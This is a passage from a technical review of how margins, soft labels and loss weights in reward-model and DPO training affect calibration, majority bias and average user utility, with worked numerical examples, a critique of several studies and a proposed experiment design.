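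*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) connects the widening to a model that Rao and Kupper published in 1967, in which judges declare a tie unless the difference they perceive exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of m, the first response wins with probability σ(d − m), the second wins with probability σ(−d − m), and otherwise they tie. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2024) derives the same expression for the probability that one response's noisy score beats the other's by more than m.

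At a gap of 0.405 and a margin of 1, the Rao-Kupper model gives a tie on the length pair a probability of about 45%, but the data contain no ties because every vote is a forced choice. Widening the gap lowers the loss by making ties less likely under the model, but it also overstates the majority.

If the developer instead drops the tie outcome and rescales the two win probabilities to add up to 1, the best gap for the length pair is about 0.28, smaller than the gap without a margin. So the exaggeration comes from not accounting for ties, and a threshold by itself would shrink the gap. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, make the general point that losses of this kind are not proper likelihoods, because the two outcomes they describe do not cover every possibility. Chen and colleagues supply the missing outcome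 by training on tied pairs with a separate loss term.

### Majority labels

When a pair keeps only its majority label, training only pushes the gap d upward, with strength σ(m − d). This push never reaches zero, so the optimal gap is still infinite. On its own, the margin m only changes how fast the gap grows. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) makes a similar observation about the KL weight in DPO.

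The speed matters because training stops at some point. The last row of the table is for a hypothetical run on one pair, in which the gap starts at 0 and grows at a rate equal to the push. It shows what the gap would be when the version without a margin reaches 3.

| | No margin | m = 0.2 | m = 0.8 | m = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push when the scores are tied | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Push at a lead of 3 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
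| Gap when training stops | 3.00 | 3.18 | 3.73 | 3.92 |

With vote-split margins, the length pair ends at a reward gap of 3.18 and the arithmetic pair at 3.73. The order is sensible, but the reward model still predicts that 96% of people prefer the short necklace answer, when 60% do. Discarding the four dissenting votes inflated the gap by far more than m, and the margin widens it further, by at most m however long training runs.

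Regularization has a similar effect to early stopping. If the developer adds a penalty of 0.05 × d² to the loss, the best gap becomes finite. It is 1.63 without a margin, 1.75 with a margin of 0.2 and 2.24 with a margin of 1.

A margin also raises the loss on pairs that the model already ranks correctly, so training keeps widening the gap between the responses. In an example from *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), the chosen response leads by 3 and the margin is 3. The loss is 0.693, the same as for a tie under the ordinary loss, whereas without the margin it would be 0.049. The paper warns that such a high loss could lead the model away from predictions it had right. The risk arises when pairs share parameters, because widening one correct gap can disturb others. It doesn't arise on an isolated pair, where the update still favours the chosen response.

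*Beyond the Binary* takes the direction of each preference from the single label in the original dataset and the margin from ten synthetic judgments by a Llama 3 model. The label and the judgments can contradict each other. Suppose the recorded label for the arithmetic pair is the misclick, with 112 as the chosen answer, and nine of the ten synthetic judgments favour 102. The formula uses the absolute value of the split, so the margin is 0.8 in favour of 112. At a tie, training pushes towards 112 with strength 0.69 instead of 0.50. A signed margin of −0.8 would cut the push to 0.31.

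Such errors partly average out. If a network treats many arithmetic pairs alike and one label in ten is wrong, the labels act as if they were pooled, and the balance above applies.

### After the policy step

Whatever gap the reward model learns, the next stage of training divides it by λ before turning it into odds. With even starting odds and λ = 0.1, the pooled-label gaps for the length pair lead to these results:

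| Margin | Short answer at λ = 1 | Short answer at λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.0% | 98.3% |
| Vote-split, 0.2 | 61.1% | 98.9% |
| Uniform, 1 | 67.5% | 99.93% |

The long answer appears about once in 59 responses without a margin, once in 91 with the vote-split margin and once in 1,500 with the uniform one. The relative differences are large, but all three models give the long answer less than 2% of the time, although four people in ten wanted it. Lowering λ from 1 to 0.1 has a much larger effect than the choice of margin. With majority labels and the gaps from the idealized run, the lower λ raises the short answer's share above 99.99% in all three cases.

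To preserve the 6 to 4 split at λ = 0.1, the reward gap would have to be about 0.04, a tenth of its value without a margin. Even a negative margin cannot shrink the gap that far. As m falls towards minus infinity, the best gap approaches half the log-odds, which is 0.20 for the length pair. At that gap, the model would still give the short answer 88% of the time.

DPO combines the two steps, so the margin acts on the language model directly. Amini and colleagues subtract it from DPO's reward gap, which is λ times a difference of log probabilities. A lead of m therefore requires multiplying the starting odds by e^(m/λ). For a margin of 1, that factor is about 22,000 at λ = 0.1 and 2.7 at λ = 1, so a margin copied to a DPO run with a different λ can have a very different effect.

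### When responses appear in several pairs

The rule that a margin never changes the winner applies only when a pair's gap can vary freely. Usually it can't, because each response has the same score in every pair. When no set of scores produces the best gap for every pair, the trained scores are a compromise. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that without a margin, this compromise gives more weight to pairs that annotators compare more often.

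Margins can create such a conflict where none existed. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C and 69.2% prefer A to C. Without margins, the best score gaps are 0.405, 0.405 and 0.811, and the first two add up to the third, up to rounding. With vote-split margins, the best gaps are 0.450, 0.450 and 0.985. The first two now add up to about 0.90, so no set of scores can satisfy all three.

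In the earlier necklace example with a third, very long answer, training on pooled labels put the long answer 0.31 ahead of the short one, although the short one won the direct vote. Vote-split margins are 0.2 for the two pairs that include the short answer and 1 for the unanimous preference for long over very long. These margins increase the long answer's lead over the short one to 0.52, even though the margin on that contested pair is small, because the large margin on the unanimous pair raises the long answer's score further. At λ = 0.1, with even starting odds, the long answer goes from about 20 times as likely as the short one to about 170 times.

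Margins can also reverse a ranking. Suppose 42% of people prefer A to B, 95% prefer A to C and 80% prefer B to C, with equal numbers of comparisons. Without margins, B comes first, about 0.02 ahead of A. With vote-split margins, A comes first by about 0.04, because the near-unanimous preference for A over C gets the largest margin. With a uniform margin of 1, B stays first. The reversal requires vote shares close to the point where A and B tie, but it shows that the effect of a margin depends on more than which option wins each pair.

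Shared parameters produce similar effects even when the preferences are consistent. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, give an example with three responses whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The model has a single adjustable parameter, which can make the first response more likely only by making the second less likely. If most comparisons are between the first and third responses, DPO raises the first and lowers the second, although the second has the highest true reward.

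In this example, vote-split margins help slightly. If the second response is compared equally often with the first and the third, the ranking without margins goes wrong once the first and third are compared more than 3.65 times as often as either other pair. Vote-split margins raise that threshold to 3.83, because the clearest preference, for the second response over the third, gets the largest margin. So a margin can correct an error or cause one, depending on which pairs compete for the same parameters.

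Some margins have a simpler effect. Lambert describes one that equals the difference between two ratings, so a response rated 5 must beat one rated 2 by 3. If every response has its own score and the higher-rated response is always the chosen one, training with this margin gives the same result as training without it and then adding each response's rating to its score. Khorasani and colleagues use the same property in a theorem, which states that margins carry extra information only if they can't be written as differences between one number per response. Vote-split margins usually can't be written this way. For example, if everyone ranks A above B above C, all three margins are 1, and no three numbers have those differences.

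In a real reward model, the network's tendency to generalize can outweigh the small adjustments a margin makes to each pair. The evidence is that the models Zhang and colleagues trained barely distinguished contested pairs from agreed ones.

### Strong feelings and wide agreement

*Beyond the Binary* describes its margin as a measure of the strength of the whole group's preference. That description is accurate if everyone has the same utilities and their choices differ only through random error, since a larger utility difference then produces wider agreement. When people want different things, the strength of their preferences may not match how widely they agree.

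*Llama 2* tried two sets of margins for its four ratings. The smaller set ran from 0 for a negligible preference through 1/3 and 2/3 to 1 for a significant one, and the larger set was 0, 1, 2 and 3. Here is how these strength margins compare with the vote-split margin on pairs where every annotator reports the same strength:

| What annotators report | Strength margin, small set | Strength margin, large set | Vote-split margin |
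|---|---|---|---|
| All ten slightly prefer A | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |
| Six strongly prefer A, four strongly prefer B | 1 | 3 | 0.2 |

When everyone slightly prefers A, the vote-split margin treats the pair as a clear case. Its push at a tie is 0.73, against 0.58 under the small strength margin. If the model only has to choose between A and B, the larger push does no harm, because nobody prefers B. It could matter if a developer adds this reward to another one, such as a safety score, because a difference that everyone considers slight might then outweigh a serious one.

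When two opposed camps both feel strongly, the strength margin can make the reward model predict near-consensus from a divided vote. With a margin of 3 on all ten labels, the best gap for the length pair is 2.32, slightly larger than the arithmetic pair's gap without a margin. The reward model then predicts that 91% of people prefer the short answer. The vote-split margin avoids this problem, but it would still be 0.2 if all ten annotators barely cared which answer was better.

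Annotators often agree more when their preferences are stronger. *Llama 2* reports that annotators agreed more often about pairs with distinct responses. Khorasani and colleagues hid one annotator's judgment in HelpSteer3, a successor to the HelpSteer2 dataset, and checked whether it matched the direction the others had chosen. It matched 96.35% of the time when the others' preferences were weak on average, and 100% of the time when they were moderate or strong.

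The test covered only cases in which all the remaining annotators agreed on the direction, so it left out most pairs with two opposed camps, where the choice of margin matters most.

A developer can also give each label its own margin, based on what that annotator reported. The two sides of a pair may then have different margins, and the majority no longer has to win. If labels for A carry the margin m_A and labels for B carry m_B, A gets the higher score only if

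p × σ(m_A) > (1 − p) × σ(m_B)

Suppose the six annotators who prefer the short necklace answer call it negligibly better, while the four who prefer the long one call it significantly better. With the large set of margins, the two sides of the inequality are 0.30 and 0.38, so the long answer wins with a lead of 0.48. The long answer would also have the higher average utility in the earlier example where the four cared much more than the six. With the small set, the sides are 0.300 and 0.292, so the short answer stays slightly ahead.

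Margins of this kind bring limited information about the intensity of preferences into training. For any margin m of zero or more, σ(m) lies between 0.5 and 1, so when the two responses have equal rewards, one label's gradient can never be more than twice as large as another's. A minority of less than a third therefore cannot win an isolated pair, however strongly its members feel and however little the others care.

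## What experiments show about smaller margins for contested pairs

Of the studies discussed here, only *Beyond the Binary* trained a reward model with a margin based on how votes split. The model's predictions came closer to people's preferences, mainly on prompts with several good answers, but the experiment was small and lacked the controls needed to show that the margin caused the improvement. The other studies set margins mostly by the strength of a preference, and several report that automatic judges preferred the resulting responses. None of them measured whether changing the margin made minorities more satisfied or increased the average benefit to users.

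### The direct test

The baseline in *Beyond the Binary* was a popular public reward model that the Open Assistant project had built by training DeBERTa-V3, a small language model, on four preference datasets. The researchers trained a second DeBERTa-V3 on the same data, with a margin based on how the votes split on each pair. Llama 3 70B generated ten synthetic votes per pair.

Both models were tested on 150 pairs, 25 from each of the four training datasets and 25 from each of two new ones, PRISM and UltraFeedback. Three annotators decided whether each prompt had one correct answer or several. They also estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each response, and the average of their estimates was used as the vote share. The table shows the correlation between the predicted shares and these averages, and the average error on a scale from 0 to 1.

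| Test pairs | Number | Correlation, baseline | Correlation, margin | Error, baseline | Error, margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several good answers | 106 | 0.572 | 0.626 | 0.263 | 0.234 |
| One correct answer | 44 | 0.802 | 0.799 | 0.163 | 0.158 |
| WebGPT | 25 | 0.677 | 0.637 | 0.171 | 0.159 |
| HH-RLHF | 25 | 0.974 | 0.974 | 0.114 | 0.108 |
| OpenAI summaries | 25 | 0.468 | 0.585 | 0.274 | 0.207 |
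| InstructGPT-J | 25 | 0.573 | 0.544 | 0.315 | 0.319 |
| PRISM | 25 | 0.472 | 0.658 | 0.275 | 0.205 |
| UltraFeedback | 25 | 0.248 | 0.277 | 0.255 | 0.270 |

Performance improved on prompts with several good answers, as hoped, and hardly changed on other prompts. Results on individual datasets were less consistent. On WebGPT the average error fell but so did the correlation, and on UltraFeedback both rose.

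These differences are small for the number of pairs. The 95% interval around the baseline's correlation of 0.572 runs from roughly 0.43 to 0.69, and for PRISM, with 25 pairs, from 0.09 to 0.73. Both improved values fall inside those ranges. Because the two models scored the same pairs, a paired test would be more sensitive than this comparison, but the paper doesn't report one. (It also gives subgroup sizes that don't add up, apparently because it swapped the numbers 34 and 40.)

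The missing controls are a bigger problem. The researchers searched for a good learning rate for the margin version but used the baseline as downloaded. They didn't retrain a model without a margin in the same way, so some of the improvement could come from better training. They also didn't try a uniform margin, so the results can't show whether contested pairs need smaller margins or any margin would have helped.

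The synthetic votes also may not measure disagreement among people. Llama 3 was prompted to identify the better answer, or the factually correct one for questions, rather than to predict how different people would choose. Ten samples from one model vary because the sampling is random, so a split mostly reflects the model's own uncertainty. Llama 3 could pick the long necklace answer all ten times, which would give the length pair a margin of 1 instead of 0.2. Llama 3 70B is also far larger than DeBERTa, and the margins may have worked by passing on information about which pairs are easy. That would be useful, but it has little to do with disagreement among people. *Beyond the Binary* itself describes the evidence as mixed on whether language models can approximate the range of human preferences.

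The test didn't use real votes either. The paper says that asking people to estimate a vote is more reliable than asking for their own choice. This is plausible with only three annotators, since three votes can produce only four shares. But the annotators may share a mistaken idea of what other people want, and a reward model that reproduces the mistake will score well on the test.

### Older experiments with strength margins

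Strength margins have been studied for longer and more extensively. In 2023, *Llama 2* compared reward models with and without a strength margin. According to *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025), the margin made the helpfulness reward model more accurate, especially when the two responses were easy to tell apart. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3.

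Amini and colleagues added an offset to DPO in 2024 and set it to the logarithm of the difference between two quality scores, so it is negative when the scores differ by less than 1. In one experiment, a classifier scored negative film reviews from 0 to 0.5 and positive ones from 1.5 to 2. A pair with scores of 1.9 and 1.8 has an offset of −2.3, while a pair with scores of 1.9 and 0.1 has an offset of 0.59. When the model being trained scores both reviews equally, the training push is 0.09 for the first pair and 0.64 for the second, compared with 0.5 in ordinary DPO. The method therefore nearly ignores pairs of similar quality, and a developer could get much of the same effect by giving those pairs less weight.

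In one experiment, GPT-2 Large was trained to write positive reviews with many settings of λ. The best runs were those that no other run beat on both sentiment and closeness to the starting model. All of the best runs used the offset with 5,000 training pairs, 66% did with 7,500, and all did with 10,000. In a similar experiment on reducing toxic text, the offset cut toxicity almost in half with 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, while plain DPO barely reduced it. With 10,000 pairs, plain DPO did nearly as well as the offset.

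In both experiments a classifier defined what counted as better, so there was no disagreement to handle. A third experiment used human quality ratings of summaries, with GPT-4 as the judge. In direct comparisons at five sampling temperatures, the offset version beat plain DPO 51%, 50%, 62%, 48% and 57% of the time. Each figure is based on 100 prompts and has a standard error of about 5 points. Only the 62% is clearly above 50%, and because it is the highest of five results, it could partly reflect chance.

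*HelpSteer2-Preference*, from NVIDIA, compared setting each pair's margin by its strength rating with multiplying the pair's loss by that rating. The researchers trained reward models from Llama 3.1 70B and tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark that measures how often a reward model scores the better of two responses higher.

| Loss | Trained from the language model | Trained from a helpfulness predictor |
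|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Strength margin, 1 to 3 | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Loss multiplied by strength, 1 to 3 | 92.7 | 93.7 |

The margin made little difference overall, but it changed some scores within the benchmark. For the models in the first column, it raised safety from 90.5 to 94.6 and lowered reasoning from 97.9 to 94.8. Multiplying the loss did better in both columns.

These results provide almost no evidence about contested pairs, because NVIDIA removed them first. For each pair, the researchers kept the three most similar ratings on a scale from −3 to 3 without a zero. They dropped the pair if those ratings were more than 2 points apart or if their average rounded to 0. Three ratings that favour different responses can pass the first filter only if each is −1 or 1, but then their average rounds to 0. So in every remaining pair labelled from three ratings, all three favoured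 the same response.

Strength ratings are expensive, so Wang, Gan and colleagues (2024), in *LRHP*, trained a model to predict them. They first trained it to represent preferences using 849,000 pairs, then used about 3,000 pairs labelled by hand on a four-point scale to teach it to predict the strength for other pairs. They report that the predicted margins worked better in DPO-style training than rule-based ones, such as a margin based on response length. The same approach might predict vote splits from a small set of pairs with many votes each, but the study didn't test this because its labels measured the difference between two responses.

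### Comparing one preference with another

Annotators may use a strength scale inconsistently, so Chittepu and colleagues propose asking which of two preferences is stronger. An annotator might report a stronger preference for 102 over 112 than for the short necklace answer over the long one. The model's current reward gap on the weaker preference then becomes the margin for the stronger one, so training pushes the model to separate the arithmetic answers by more than the necklace answers. To keep training stable, they take this gap from a slowly updated copy of the model and limit it to between 0 and 10.

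Their main experiment used UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses that language models had scored, and derived the stronger preference from those scores. They trained Llama 3.2 3B with six versions of DPO, with six random seeds each. In the table, accuracy is the share of test pairs that the model ranks correctly, and correlation compares its reward gaps with the score gaps. UltraRM, a reward model, judged the responses.

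| Version of DPO | Accuracy | Correlation | Win rate against plain DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 71.2% | 0.294 | – |
| Uniform margin of 1 | 71.2% | 0.293 | 54.9% |
| Margin equal to the score gap | 71.9% | 0.343 | 61.3% |
| Loss multiplied by the score gap | 72.1% | 0.338 | 53.7% |
| Compared preferences, all equally often | 80.0% | 0.245 | 57.8% |
| Compared preferences, random pairs | 71.1% | 0.364 | 62.4% |

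The uniform margin is a control that *Beyond the Binary* lacks. It left accuracy and correlation unchanged but won 54.9% of comparisons, achieving over 40% of the advantage of margins based on the score gap. Uniform margins may help simply by moving the model further from its starting point, since they require a larger lead on every pair. The rest of the advantage is better evidence that the size of each margin matters.

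The last two rows show a trade-off. When the researchers paired preferences so that each was the stronger one equally often, the model learned to rank many weak preferences correctly, but it did worse on strong ones and won fewer comparisons. When they paired preferences at random, strong preferences appeared more often, and the model wrote better responses according to the judge. Chittepu and colleagues conclude that models can overfit to weak preferences. This is consistent with using smaller margins for close pairs, but it may not apply to contested pairs, on which annotators may have strong preferences in opposite directions.

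The strength comparisons don't explain the 80% accuracy. This version's accuracy rose slightly when the researchers flipped comparisons at random, even when they flipped half of them, which removes all information about strength. Both versions also had twice as many training examples as the others, because the researchers built two comparisons for every preference in the dataset. The random version's win rate fell as the researchers added noise, so the comparisons probably contributed to that win rate.

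The researchers also had GPT-4.1 mini make the comparisons, starting from 5,000 preferences. The random version beat plain DPO 65% of the time, compared with 58% for score-gap margins and 54% for a uniform margin. Accuracy was between 61% and 64% for all versions, including plain DPO, so the differences in win rate had little to do with ranking more test pairs correctly.

Chittepu and colleagues also prove a theorem that might seem to count against small margins. It bounds the error rate of a linear reward model by the training loss plus a term that grows with

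√(1/m₁² + 1/m₂² + … + 1/mₙ²)

One pair with a margin of 0.01 adds as much to this sum as 10,000 pairs with a margin of 1. An even split has a vote-split margin of 0, which makes its term infinite and the bound useless. But an upper bound doesn't show that small margins do harm. The theorem also counts an error whenever the labelled response doesn't score higher, even on an evenly split pair, where neither order is really wrong.

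### Adding a learned scale

The most recent of these studies, by Khorasani and colleagues in September 2026, combines a strength margin m of 1, 2 or 3 with a scale q for each prompt. The scale is meant to capture how uncertain the preferences about a prompt are, and it lies between 0.5 and 2. The researchers tested two ways to combine them inside the logistic function:

d / q − m  (advantage-only)

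(d − m) / q  (whole-residual)

For a prompt with a margin of 2 and a scale of 1.5, the preferred response must lead by more than 3 for the expression in the first formula to be positive. More uncertainty therefore calls for a larger lead, which is the reverse of a vote-split margin. In the second formula, the required lead stays at 2, but the loss changes less steeply, and the size of its gradient at a tie falls from 0.88 to 0.53.

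To learn the scale, the researchers trained five pilot models, each on four fifths of the prompts, and recorded each model's reward gaps on the remaining fifth. They then trained a small network to predict from the prompt which scale would best fit the difference between these gaps and the margins. They fixed the scale before training the final model.

The table gives win rates against plain DPO on HelpSteer3, which contains human strength ratings. Another reward model, Skywork, judged the responses, and ties count as half a win.

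| Version | Llama 3.2 1B, 400 prompts | Llama 3.2 1B, 800 prompts | Llama 3.1 8B, 400 prompts | Llama 3.1 8B, 800 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength margin only | 50.5% | 50.6% | 58.1% | 54.8% |
| Advantage-only | 58.3% | 56.9% | 54.5% | 53.3% |
| Whole-residual | 58.8% | 55.9% | 59.4% | 55.8% |
| Whole-residual, adjusted for length | 62.6% | 61.5% | 68.0% | 65.3% |

A strength margin alone had no visible effect on the smaller model and a modest effect on the larger one. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark with a different judge, it did slightly worse than plain DPO, with a length-controlled win rate of 15.7% compared with 16.4%. The researchers also tested the offset method of Amini and colleagues with offsets of 0.75, 1.5 and 2.25, which are the same strength margins made a quarter smaller. This method won between 51% and 56% of comparisons on these four tests.

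The best version divides each response's log-probability ratio by the response's length. With the scale fixed at 1, this version won 62.0% and 56.6% of comparisons on the larger model. In a direct comparison, the learned-scale version beat the fixed-scale version 57.7% of the time (95% interval: 54.3% to 61.0%), so learning the scale seems to help. No condition removed the margin from the length-adjusted version, so the margin's own contribution is unknown. The main results also come from a single training seed, so the intervals don't include variation between training runs.

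The scale does not measure controversy either, because with one pair per prompt, the same data fit many combinations of scales and reward gaps. Only 12 of the 22,756 prompts in HelpSteer3, and none in HelpSteer2, met the paper's condition for separating the scale from the reward gap. Khorasani and colleagues also prove that two prompts with equally strong preferences can have different scales because their response lengths vary by different amounts.

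An earlier version of the method did try to learn the scale from disagreement, using a small network trained to predict how widely annotators' ratings of a pair were spread. Its predictions had a correlation of only 0.015 with the actual spread when given the prompt, and 0.027 when given the responses as well. The best policy trained with such a scale still won 56.0% of comparisons on the 400 prompts, and 54.4% and 55.1% on the 800 prompts with two different training seeds. These rates are close to the 55.9% for the main whole-residual version. A better win rate therefore doesn't show that a method has identified the pairs people disagree about, even if it was trained to do so.

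In the same paper's audit, which used 7,165 held-out votes, stronger preferences predicted more agreement from another annotator. This supports treating strength ratings as informative. Using margins of 1, 2 and 3 also assumes that the step from "slightly better" to "better" is the same size as the next step up, and Khorasani and colleagues point out that the audit doesn't show this.

### What the studies measured

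| Study | What set the margin | Uniform margin for comparison | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Llama 2* | Human strength ratings | No | Accuracy |
| Amini and colleagues | Classifier scores or human quality ratings | Only in a method with a different loss | Classifier score, distance from the starting model, judged win rate |
| *HelpSteer2-Preference* | Human strength ratings | No | Accuracy |
| *Beyond the Binary* | Synthetic votes | No | Correlation and error against estimated vote shares |
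| Wang and colleagues | Predicted strength | Yes | Correlation with human strength labels, judged win rate |
| Chittepu and colleagues | Scores or comparisons of preferences | Yes | Accuracy, correlation with score gaps, judged win rate |
| Khorasani and colleagues | Human strength ratings | Only in a method with a different loss | Judged win rate, reward score |

Only *Beyond the Binary* measured calibration, meaning how closely the predicted share of people who prefer each response matches the actual share. None of the seven papers measured minority satisfaction or average utility under different margins.

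A judged win rate is a poor substitute for either. Suppose the judge always prefers the short necklace answer, and a model that always gives this answer competes against one that gives it 60% of the time. The first model never gives the detailed answer that the minority wants, yet it wins 40% of the comparisons and ties the rest, for a win rate of 70% counting ties as half. If the four people who want detail care much more than the other six, as in the earlier example, average utility is 0.52 with the first model and 0.62 with the second.

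### From calibration to average benefit

To use *Beyond the Binary* as evidence that the margin reduces social distortion, a reader has to infer that the margin improves calibration, that better calibration reduces majority bias, and that less majority bias raises average utility.

The first is plausible but depends on the measure, because correlation can improve while the predictions get worse. In the idealized run with majority labels described earlier, the model without a margin ended with a gap of 3 for both test pairs, so it predicted a share of 95.3% for each. With vote-split margins, it predicted 96.0% for the length pair and 97.7% for the arithmetic pair. This put the pairs in the right order, which improves correlation, but the true shares are 60% and 90%, and the average error rose from 20.3 to 21.8 points. The average errors in *Beyond the Binary* mostly fell, which is more encouraging,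 though they don't show whether the reward model had been overestimating or underestimating majorities.

On prompts with several good answers, the average error fell from 26.3 points without the margin to 23.4 with it. Suppose the reward model was overestimating majorities. For the length pair, where 60% prefer the short answer, errors of that size would mean a predicted share of 86.3% without the margin and 83.4% with it. Training a language model on these rewards with λ = 0.1 would magnify the remaining error. From even starting odds, the model would give the long answer once in 98 million responses without the margin and once in 10 million with it. Even a perfectly calibrated reward model would lead to the long answer only once in 59 responses. At λ = 1, the long answer's share would match the reward model's prediction, rising from 13.7% to 16.6% with the margin. *Beyond the Binary* didn't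 train a language model with its reward model, so this step is untested.

The last inference depends on what is at stake for each group. The next table shows the average utility that would result from the reward gaps calculated for the length pair with pooled labels.

| Stakes and KL weight | No margin | Vote-split margin, 0.2 | Uniform margin, 1 | Best available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The four care much more, λ = 1 | 0.624 | 0.621 | 0.605 | 0.780 |
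| The four care much more, λ = 0.1 | 0.524 | 0.523 | 0.520 | 0.780 |
| Equal stakes, λ = 1 | 0.704 | 0.704 | 0.707 | 0.720 |
| Equal stakes, λ = 0.1 | 0.719 | 0.720 | 0.720 | 0.720 |

When the four care much more, a smaller margin is better than the uniform one, but it removes only a small part of the loss. When stakes are equal, the more biased model is slightly better for the average user. In the tied vote used earlier to explain distortion, a margin based on the vote split would be 0 and change nothing, even though one response had about 2.5 times the average utility of the other.

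Margins can raise average utility while making calibration worse. If each annotator's label has its own strength margin, the large margins from *Llama 2* can put the long necklace answer ahead by 0.48 when the four annotators who prefer it feel strongly and the six who prefer the short answer have negligible preferences. The reward model then predicts that 38% of people prefer the short answer, when 60% do. At λ = 1, however, average utility is 0.68, compared with 0.62 for the perfectly calibrated model. A developer who chose margins by calibration alone would therefore reject the ones that give users higher average utility.

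### An experiment that would decide it

A suitable experiment would start with people whose preferences are already known. The developer could ask several hundred participants to compare short and long answers to a set of prompts, and to answer some of the questions again a week later. It would then group them by the preferences that persisted. Half of each group would label the training pairs, and the other half would only rate responses from the finished models, so that nobody rates a model trained on their own votes.

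The training data should include pairs that divide people by taste, factual pairs that divide them because the question is hard, and pairs on which nearly everyone agrees. Even with 20 votes per pair, each pair's vote share would be uncertain, but averages over many pairs would be far more precise. For the conditions that use margins, the developer would draw one vote at random as each pair's label and keep it across these conditions, so that only the margins change.

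The conditions also need the same average margin. Otherwise a comparison between vote-split margins and a uniform margin of 1 would mix up the size of the margins with their distribution. In a dataset with equal numbers of length pairs and arithmetic pairs, the average vote-split margin is 0.5, so that should be the uniform margin too. A reversed condition would give the contested pairs the large margins. The soft-label condition would use the vote share itself as the training target, without a margin. These are the predictions for a network that learns each kind of pair separately:

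| Condition | Margin, length pair | Margin, arithmetic pair | Predicted share for the short answer | Predicted share for 102 | Long answer at λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin, or soft labels | 0 | 0 | 60.0% | 90.0% | 1 in 59 |
| Vote-split | 0.2 | 0.8 | 61.1% | 94.8% | 1 in 91 |
| Uniform | 0.5 | 0.5 | 63.0% | 93.3% | 1 in 208 |
| Reversed | 0.8 | 0.2 | 65.5% | 91.4% | 1 in 619 |

A sixth condition would assign the vote-split margins to pairs at random. If this works as well as the real vote-split condition, matching each pair's margin to its votes provides no benefit. If the reversed condition also works as well, the benefit doesn't come from giving contested pairs smaller margins.

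The predicted differences are small, so the developer should repeat each condition with several training seeds and measure some outcomes by counting. An 80% chance of distinguishing a rate of 1 in 91 from 1 in 208 at the 5% significance level requires about 3,200 independent responses per condition, which a language model can produce cheaply. Human ratings of every response would be expensive and noisy. Participants could instead rate a sample of short and long answers, and the developer could weight the ratings by how often each model gives each kind. Running the experiment at both λ = 1 and λ = 0.1 would show how much of any improvement in the reward model carries over to the responses users see.

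The developer should report each group's average rating alongside the overall average. The group averages would show whether the minority is better off, even if a rating of 7 doesn't mean the same benefit to everyone. The overall average does assume that ratings are comparable between people, so the developer should check whether the conditions rank the same when people's ratings are scaled in other ways. The developer should also include both prompts on which the minority has more at stake and prompts on which the stakes are equal, because the theory predicts that the same margins will raise average utility in one case and lower it in the other.

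## Soft labels, weights and discarded pairs

A margin changes how far ahead the preferred response has to be. Developers can also train the model toward a softer target than a clear win, weight a pair's loss so that the pair counts for more or less, or leave the pair out. Some of the researchers who developed these methods want the model to learn from dissenting labels, while others see them as errors to correct.

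### Soft labels

A *soft label* is a target t, between 0 and 1, for the predicted share of people who prefer the first response. The loss becomes

loss = −t × log σ(d) − (1 − t) × log σ(−d)

which is lowest where σ(d) = t. If t is the vote share p, this is the average of the ordinary loss over the pooled labels. Ten separate examples of the length pair, six won by the short answer and four by the long one, have the same average loss as one example with a target of 0.6. Both lead to a reward gap of 0.405. The same holds in expectation when the dataset has only one label, from a randomly chosen annotator who picks the short answer with probability 0.6.

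A soft label taken from the votes adds no information beyond the pooled labels. It does make training steadier, because each update uses the whole vote, and it stops pairs with five annotators from counting more than pairs with three. But it doesn't prevent the later amplification. With λ = 0.1 and even starting odds, the model still gives the short answer 98.3% of the time.

The target can also come from ratings. *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2024) sets it to σ(γ × quality gap), where the quality gap is the difference between the two responses' ratings and γ is a constant. In the paper's illustration, a poem rated 10 gets a target of 0.95 against one rated 1, and 0.7 against one rated 7. A single ordinary label sets the target to 1 in both cases, which no finite reward gap can reach. Adding a margin does not solve this problem, but a target below 1 gives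 training a stopping point.

Kim and colleagues trained Google's Gemma models on UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 rated the responses, and on SHP, where the ratings are net votes on Reddit answers. GPT-4 then marked the trained models' answers out of 10 on the MT-bench benchmark. After training on UltraFeedback, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 7.53 with soft targets and 7.40 with plain DPO. After training on SHP, it scored 7.23 and 6.49, so plain DPO did worse than no preference training (6.84). They suggest that the difference is larger on SHP because human preferences are noisy.

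Neither dataset shows how people split on a pair, though. GPT-4 gives a single opinion, and net votes don't show disagreement. An answer with 50 upvotes and 45 downvotes scores the same as one with 5 upvotes and no downvotes. The researchers also chose γ for its accuracy on held-out pairs, which doesn't ensure that the targets match real vote shares.

*FGD-Align* (Pan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) builds the target from several annotators' graded choices. A clear preference for the first response counts as 0.9, a slight one as 0.7, a tie as 0.5, a slight preference for the second response as 0.3, and a clear one as 0.1. Each number has a band of 0.1 on either side to represent the annotator's uncertainty. The method combines the annotators' numbers for each criterion, such as helpfulness, then averages the criteria, giving more weight to those on which annotators agree.

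The formula can weaken minority preferences, although Pan and colleagues present it as a way to preserve them. It ranks annotators by how close they are to the group's consensus. With four annotators, the closest and the furthest each get about 7% of the weight, and the two in between get about 42% each. If three annotators clearly prefer A and one clearly prefers B, a plain average gives 0.70, while the formula gives 0.83, above even the vote share of 0.75. If all ten annotators of the length pair had clear preferences, its target would be 0.68.

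The uncertainty bands have no effect on the target because they all have the same width and cancel out in the final average. The paper reports 90.0% accuracy with the bands and 85.5% without them, but this difference probably has another cause, such as variation between training runs.

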